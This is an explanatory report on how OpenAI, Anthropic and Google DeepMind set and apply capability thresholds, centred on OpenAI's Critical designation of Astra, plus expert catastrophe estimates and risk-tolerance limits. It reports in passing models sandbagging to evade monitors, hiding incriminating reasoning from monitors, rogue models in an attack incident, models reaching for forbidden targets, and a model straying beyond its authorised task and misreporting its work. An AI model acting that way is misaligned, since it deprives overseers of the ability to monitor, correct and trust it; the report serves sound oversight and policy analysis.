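Two companies can set the same threshold but commit to different responses when a model reaches it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy tied levels of capability to required protections called AI Safety Levels. Under this policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

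Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause harm with them. This would probably require much stronger security against theft than the threshold for known weapons does. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons, extend them to more kinds of request, and work to identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers.

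Anthropic defends the gap by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The same collective action problem makes safety testing a disadvantage in a race. The argument is reasonable, but the newer version changes the threshold's purpose. Crossing a threshold could stop a company from going further under the first version, whereas now it mainly triggers analysis and some extra protections unless competitors accept similar limits.

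OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions would slow a race, but two companies could still take turns lowering their safeguards, with the second staying slightly more protective than the first each time.

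Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a detailed safety argument. It also requires this review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In an update of 17 April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks before a model reaches a critical level.

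All these documents are provisional. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the document in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed a model at Critical. Anthropic is considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

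### What gets no threshold

The companies have not set thresholds for every danger, and the dangers they leave out sometimes differ. The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers all four, but its Preparedness Framework does not.

| Danger | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.1 |
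|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Three tiers | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, no levels | In the CBRN category, but threat models still under research | No threshold of their own |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | Three tiers | No threshold of their own |
| Faster AI research | High and Critical | Considered under loss of control | One threshold |
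| Misaligned or uncontrolled systems | Several abilities under research, no levels | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold, for systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, no tiers | No threshold of its own |

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage differs from the others because it depends partly on how people use the system. A model meets it if people rely on the model heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has a moderate ability to act alone and conceal what it is doing. This partly addresses Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that company frameworks pay too little attention to what a model's surroundings allow it to do.

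OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses. It closely tracks a capability, and gives it thresholds, only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
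- Net new: the harm was not possible at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same kind of attacker with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm would be immediate or beyond repair.

A risk that fails a single criterion gets no threshold, even if it easily meets the other four. The criteria exclude slow and widely spread harms almost by design. Mass unemployment caused by AI might do enough economic damage to count as severe, but it would probably develop over years and governments could respond to it. Dependence on one supplier, as in the CrowdStrike failure, comes from customers' decisions, so no test of a model would detect it.

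There is a good case for criteria of this kind. A threshold is useful only if a developer can tell when a model has reached it and can respond. No laboratory test can show that a model will put a million people out of work, and filtering its answers would not prevent that. Setting thresholds for every conceivable harm would also draw attention away from the few harms that could kill thousands of people in a week.

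But the criteria favour harms that are easy to test over severe harms that are hard to test. Few dangers are more severe than nuclear weapons, yet OpenAI moved them to its research list in 2025. It explained that making a weapon requires rare materials, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a good reason to worry less about AI's contribution, but the secrecy only explains why OpenAI cannot measure it.

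OpenAI also applies the criteria with some flexibility, so a vague route to harm does not always disqualify a capability. For example, it tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is much less specific than the steps leading from a biology model to an attack. Tracking it may well be right, since faster research could increase every other danger.

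Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that organisations tend to overlook because they are hard to measure and fit no one's existing responsibilities. Many of the harms that fail OpenAI's criteria fit this description. A gradual loss of human skills, for instance, has no obvious test and no team that would have to act on a bad result. Without a threshold, no level of AI capability automatically obliges a company to reassess such harms, though the company may still pay attention to them and other laws and policies may cover them.

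### How persuasion left and returned

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's categories in April 2025, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its criteria for severe harm. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence campaigns. It also supports technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-generated material came from.

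OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails, and the answer isn't obvious. Although misleading one voter does little damage and people can correct a false belief, an election decided by misleading messages might be impossible to rerun, and a campaign that persuaded many people to refuse treatment during an epidemic could kill thousands. Both cases have an identifiable chain of causes, so persuasion is probably weakest on the measurement criterion.

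Suppose a conversation with a model changes the vote of one person in a hundred. A trial with 100 volunteers would find one changed vote on average, and chance could easily produce or hide a change that small. If ten million voters had the same conversation, the model would change 100,000 votes. The harm depends much more on how many people the model reaches than on how persuasive each conversation is, and no one can tell from a test before release who will use the model or for what.

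This supports OpenAI's preference for watching how people use a released model. But monitoring usually detects a campaign only after it has begun, and a company could combine it with a threshold. The company could require closer monitoring from the first day for models above a certain level of persuasiveness, just as models above a certain level of biological skill need stronger filters.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in particular high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. The announcement by Flynn and colleagues gives no figures for how large or widespread the change must be, so it is not yet clear that two evaluators would agree on when a model had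 crossed the threshold.

OpenAI had to address harmful manipulation again because the EU's Code of Practice includes it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. The framework has a table of tiers for each of the other three risks, but it does not yet set a level at which OpenAI must act on manipulation. A short paragraph describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory and again recommends monitoring after release. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation.

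### A limit on general ability

Thresholds for particular harms can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. Late in 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed adding general limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the industry could move the limits as safety methods improved.

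OpenAI suggests basing these thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Perplexity is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, raised to the power −1/N, where N is the number of words. If a model gave the words in a two-word text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

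A general measure could catch a model whose dangers nobody had foreseen. But much like computing power, it does not show what the model might do or which safeguard would help. OpenAI proposes that the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Progress would then depend on this one safeguard, whatever the eventual threat.

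OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values are hard to compare between laboratories. Two models could have the same perplexity even though one could solve far harder problems if given time to reason. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

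## How is it decided that a model has crossed a threshold?

Developers can't observe a capability directly, so someone has to judge whether a model's performance on a set of tasks amounts to the ability a threshold describes. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI made this judgement about a new model, Astra, and announced each step as it went. Critics thought the company had already failed to recognise an earlier case of a model crossing a threshold.

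### What a test result can show

Suppose a company decides that solving 60 out of 100 hacking tasks would suggest a dangerous level of skill, and its model solves 40. A determined user with better tools or more time might get the model to solve more. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the point of testing is to find an upper limit. It proposes adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how many more tasks the model could complete with better tools. With a buffer of 10 tasks, the model in the example could reach 50 and the company could rule out the dangerous level, but with a buffer of 25 it could reach 65 and the company could not. OpenAI's framework has no explicit buffer, though the company says it takes the uncertainty into account.

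A low score also means little if the model held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. Astra was acting under instruction, so this isn't evidence that it hid its abilities in other tests, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

High scores may overstate what a model can do. Most tests use a proxy, a task that resembles the dangerous one but is safer or easier to score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the score may be inflated because the model may have read about those flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then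 built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

Failing a hard test by a wide margin can help rule out a capability level, but passing a proxy test shows only that the model may have reached it. OpenAI makes its final decision using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and in practice it has applied a level's safeguards when it could not rule the level out.

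### The cost of each mistake

A developer can wrongly treat a harmless model as dangerous or a dangerous one as harmless. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of safeguards it doesn't need, and *M* the expected cost of leaving off safeguards it does need. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is true whenever *p* is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 billion and missing ones $49 billion, the developer should add safeguards once it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, rather than wait for proof.

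A false alarm still has considerable downsides. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Astra's safeguards may also stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This can even reduce safety, since the model may refuse to help a hospital's engineers test their own systems.

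If a company fails to notice that a dangerous model has crossed a threshold, the model goes without the protection that the company itself thinks it needs. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, such as its employees' coding agents and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

The main weakness of the "cannot rule out" rule is that it sets no numerical limit. OpenAI does not say how small the probability of a risk must be to rule it out. The result therefore depends on how cautious the company is, and a careless one could rule out a risk after a model scores poorly on a single test, while a very cautious one might never do so. Companies can also come to apply the rule routinely. In December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a "high" cyber risk. That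 is sensible preparation, but if a company gives every new model the same label, the label no longer helps people tell which models are more dangerous.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the level above. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, stated that the company could not rule this out.

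On 1 September OpenAI went further and named Astra its first Critical model. The most direct evidence came from long tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. They gave it web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and asked it to break into widely used, well-protected software in a laboratory setting. After 29 hours Astra had an attack on a browser that reached the computer running it. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of an operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

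The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results are compatible, because a failure in one company's tests does not disprove a success in another's. But part of the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert tests showed success against one browser and one operating system. The designation was therefore a cautious judgement, which is justified because missing a Critical model would do more harm than wrongly designating one.

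OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a demonstration attack for a flaw. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for such work, and a programme for defenders was to follow.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

For each Critical threshold, the Preparedness Framework contains a blunt instruction. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". In its announcement of 7 August, OpenAI described something milder. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's own account of the pauses runs as follows:

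- After the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- On 7 August, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements.
- On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold and many Astra projects remained paused. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.
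- On 28 August, it restarted the large run, saying that the new requirements were in place.
- On 1 September, it named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI therefore stopped the work it considered unprotected and continued the rest. Whether this kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If the duty began with the formal designation on 1 September, no work had to stop, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient that same day. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, which suggests that the duty began by 7 August at the latest.

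Even then, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the instruction no longer applied. The instruction ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is easier than building them, and its requirements of 7 August could count as that specification. But the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical model must stop criminals from using it for serious attacks and must quickly contain the model if it acts without permission. It set no figure for how reliably they must do so, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI met a Critical standard or described what it had already built.

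OpenAI's published test results are encouraging but leave gaps. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have to get past other filters. OpenAI also recreated the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face incident and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, however, OpenAI added to the system card that having no failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

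The monitors are the second line of defence, and they work partly by reading Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. This makes Astra harder to monitor, even though it is the more dangerous model and OpenAI relies on monitoring to contain it. OpenAI responds that Astra is also less inclined to break the rules. That may be true, but it makes the case for release depend more on the alignment tests.

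### Had an earlier model already crossed the line?

Two weeks before the first announcement about Astra, several AI safety advocates argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack already met the definition of Critical, a designation that would have triggered the instruction to halt. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation.

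Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. They had worked alone for days and combined several "zero-day" exploits, attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. But he also pointed out that the threshold's reference to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" is ambiguous. It could mean that a model must be able to exploit even the most serious flaws, such as those that give control of an operating system's core, or that flaws of any severity count. The attack is much stronger evidence of Critical capability on the second reading than on the first.

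The definition also does not say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. It describes the ability of a model, whereas about 700 agents took part in the attack. But OpenAI let Astra use dozens of agents in the tests that led to its designation, which weakens the argument that the attack falls outside the definition.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the designation. On 7 August it stated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. It did not mention the other, an unreleased research model. By calling Astra its first Critical model, OpenAI implied that the research model had never received that label. The critics had enough evidence for a "cannot rule out" finding, the standard OpenAI applied to Astra two weeks later, though they did not prove their case. The operating-system attack in Astra's tests was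 also the kind of evidence that Johnson thought the stricter reading might require.

In an earlier dispute, in February, critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this.

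Both sides could cite the same table. Its column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The critics' reading is more natural, because a reader would expect a condition on a requirement to be stated with the requirement. The online critic had noticed the ambiguity in 2025, soon after the framework appeared.

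OpenAI's reading also creates a practical problem, because the company is still researching long-range autonomy and has set no threshold or fixed test for it. A safeguard that depends on this ability would apply only once OpenAI decided that the model had it, and OpenAI has not yet settled how to measure it. As Johnson noted in July, the models that attacked Hugging Face plainly had long-range autonomy.

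### Why biology is harder to settle

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attack real software in a laboratory and then report the flaws it finds to the software's makers. A successful attack comes close to demonstrating the dangerous ability directly. Biology has no safe equivalent, so developers rely far more on proxies.

Some of these tests have had flaws. In one test of Critical ability in biology, OpenAI showed the model five proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Each question had only one right answer, but the model was not supposed to have that information. OpenAI then found that a label in the test's software had revealed it to some early versions of its models. Guessing with this information would score about 20%, and OpenAI's experts had set 30% as the score that would cause concern. Astra scored zero, but OpenAI still retired the test.

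OpenAI retired another test because the scorer was a computer model, so a high score might mean only that Astra had learned to reproduce the scorer's mistakes. In a replacement test, the model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Astra did not reach the level of concern. OpenAI set that level after surveying 14 outside experts and admits it was difficult to choose.

The best way to find out whether AI helps novices is to test them in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the workflow for producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference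 that could easily be due to chance.

This gives some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but less than the percentages suggest, because they represent only four people in one group and five in the other. Even if AI had doubled the true chance of success, a trial of this size would usually have missed it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times (a large help).

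The trial cannot settle the question for later models. It took a summer to run and longer to analyse, and by the time the results appeared, developers had released more capable systems. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models, recorded its highest score yet on one set of virology questions for Astra, though Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another SecureBio test. Only a new trial could show whether better answers lead to better laboratory work.

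A larger trial would not settle where the threshold lies. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful" help for novices, and the online critic points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of them or all of them. If a larger trial showed that a future model raised the completion rate from 6% to 9%, someone would still have to decide whether that increase was meaningful.

Experiments are even harder to run for the higher threshold. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with new ones. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would need many of the rare specialists whom a CB-2 model could replace, and no one could recruit enough of them. A finding that a model falls short of CB-2 therefore has to rest on proxies and the opinions of experts who have worked with the model.

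### Who decides, and who can check?

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. The group recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticises OpenAI's change of corporate structure, describes the board's committee as supposedly able to stop a model's release.

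All these people belong to the organisation that wants to sell the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the advisory group, make its thresholds measurable and notify the authorities when a model crosses one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists.

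Outsiders can check some of the work. Irregular and SecureBio tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published results from both, including some that did not support the Critical designation. But OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing, and it may shorten or withhold findings. It has not named the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, because criminals could use the details before the makers repair the flaws. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public cannot check the strongest evidence.

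After the summer, OpenAI added more stages to the process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before release to customers. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but this is not guaranteed.

### Promises to pause

Both companies have loosened their commitments. OpenAI once promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

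Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the original commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, so a pause now depends on its competitive position as well as on the danger. If two companies with this policy were level with each other, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models had become.

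Yet OpenAI paused more of its work in 2026 than its written promises clearly required. In September it abandoned the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, without announcing that the model had crossed any new threshold. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026). These problems concern what a model tends to do, so a threshold for what it *can* do would not have detected them.

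*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, by the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. A regulator would face the same uncertain tests and need much of the same expertise, but it would not lose sales by delaying a release, and a company that had decided to go ahead could not simply overrule it.

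## How likely is each kind of risk to become catastrophic, and how much risk is tolerated?

Any company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance that the model will contribute to a disaster. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on its size and on how much risk society is willing to bear. Experts have estimated the chance for many kinds of AI risk, and regulators in older industries have set limits on dangers such as plane crashes and nuclear accidents. These estimates and limits are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

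### What the experts estimated

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Each of the 272 experts rated only the risks they knew about from the 24 in the MIT repository. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level was over the next five years. An expert who gave 15 points to the top level was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage.

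The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation | Experts in the area |
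|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% | 71 |

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It was at least 5% for every other risk.

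These five risks have the highest average severity, but not the highest chances of catastrophe. Misalignment is missing from the table even though the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the figure for false information. A risk can have a high average severity because experts expect a lot of serious harm that stops short of catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should therefore use the chance of catastrophe rather than average severity.

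Mitigation lowered the figures for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the most, by about ten percentage points each. This might mean that these risks are the easiest to reduce. Saeri and colleagues point out that it could also mean that work on them has already begun, or that high figures have further to fall. Comparing proportional reductions partly corrects for differences in the starting figures. The figure for competition fell by more than half, while those for dangerous capabilities and weapons fell by a little over 40%.

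However, the study did not specify the mitigations, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict licensing system. The falls in estimated risk therefore show how much the experts trusted reasonable policies in general, but give little guidance on which policy to adopt.

### Who answered, and what they had in mind

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 experts directly or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or signed up on a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to study its dangers and to volunteer for a long survey about them.

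Asking people to rate only their own specialisms may strengthen this effect, since people who have spent years on one danger may be especially worried about it. It also made some groups small, with the number of raters ranging from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Environmental harm's place among the five most persistent risks therefore depends on the smallest group.

Subject experts are not necessarily good forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that they often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than do superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The researchers say their own averages broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that 20% and 2% would meet. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for catastrophes with a threshold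 of 800 million deaths.

The way the experts recorded their answers may also have raised the figures. An expert who had no idea how severe a risk was might spread the points evenly, which would give catastrophe 20%. One who thought the chance was one in 10,000 would have to give it a hundredth of a point, and might put down one or two points instead. The results for AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, make this more plausible. The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems and experts struggled to interpret the question, yet their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still at least 5%.

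An average can also obscure large disagreements. If 80 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 85%, the average is 21%, which is far from either group's estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. In the comments on misalignment, some feared it could cause a catastrophe very quickly, while others thought current systems had no goals of their own.

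The intervals in the table show how different the average might have been with another group of similar experts, not how much these experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the answers and measuring how much the average varies. If thousands of experts all made the same mistake, the interval would be very narrow but the average would still be wrong.

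Experts may also have pictured different kinds of catastrophe. One expert who rated discrimination thought it would be extremely difficult to keep losses below $20 billion a year. Five years of such losses would total $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe. The severity scale has no rule on whether the money must be lost in a single event, so some experts may have counted losses that accumulated over years while others imagined a sudden disaster.

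Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Weather forecasts of a 20% chance of rain can be checked by seeing whether it rained on about a fifth of those days, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The experts also gave their final answers eight months before the Hugging Face incident, so the figures do not reflect what they may have learned from it. The study is good evidence that many specialists take catastrophe seriously, but weaker evidence about which risk is the worst, because the intervals for all five risks in the table overlap.

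### Why the percentages cannot be added

The probabilities of eighteen 10% risks can't simply be added, because the total would be 180%. If the risks were independent, so that one catastrophe made the others no more or less likely, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But if the experts had described the same possible event in 18 ways, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10%.

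The same calculation for the five risks in the table gives a wide range, depending on how the risks are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the largest single figure, if the other four catastrophes could occur only as part of the most likely one. It would be 63% if the five were independent, and about 90% if no two could happen together.

The risks clearly overlap a lot, as dangerous capabilities and weapons do. Competition between developers overlaps even more, because a catastrophe caused by a hastily released system would nearly always fall under another risk too. This makes 63% look too high, but we can't tell from the study by how much. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer from the 18 figures that at least one catastrophe is highly likely.

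Another difficulty is that different people rated each risk. The average for weapons comes from one group and the average for concentrated power from another, so the figures together may not reflect any one person's beliefs. A better way to get a total would be to ask every expert for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe of any kind.

### How much probability is too much?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which published a summary of the study, argues that most established systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Such systems often use risk thresholds, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how AI developers could use them too. For example, a threshold might be that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

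At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them use capability thresholds instead. Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

Regulators usually need more than one limit, because a probability that is acceptable for a small accident may be far too high for a large one. Some set their limits on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of deaths (N). A limit that slopes downwards allows less probability as the harm grows. For example, a regulator might accept a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills ten or more people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills 100 or more, with the permitted chance falling tenfold each time the deaths rise tenfold. For a million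 or more deaths, the limit would be a 1 in 10 million chance each year.

The steepness of the line reflects a moral judgement. On this line, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as ten that kill 100 each. If the permitted chance fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the regulator would be treating the single large accident as much worse. That may be justified, because a very large disaster can overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would help people recover from several smaller ones.

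Many industries also set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower limit, below which it needs no further action. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find this rule vague and say it can discourage innovation, but it gives companies a reason to keep improving after they have met the minimum standard.

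Limiting the risk from each AI model does not limit the total risk. If 20 developers each released a model with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, even though each developer had kept its own risk below 1%. A regulator who wanted to keep the total at 1% would have to divide that amount among the developers and reduce each one's share whenever another entered the market.

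### Comparing AI with nuclear plants and aircraft

A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 2.1% a year. Koessler and colleagues give official limits from two other industries. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

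The Delphi figure of 2.1% a year is the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world, while the upper nuclear limit applies to one person's chance of dying, so the two can't be compared directly, even though the first number is about 200 times the second. If a catastrophe killed one million of the world's 8 billion people at random, each person's chance of dying in it would be 2.1% × 1/8,000, or about 2.6 in a million per year. That is well under the upper limit and slightly above the lower one, so an official applying only this rule would tell developers to reduce the risk where practicable but would not forbid it.

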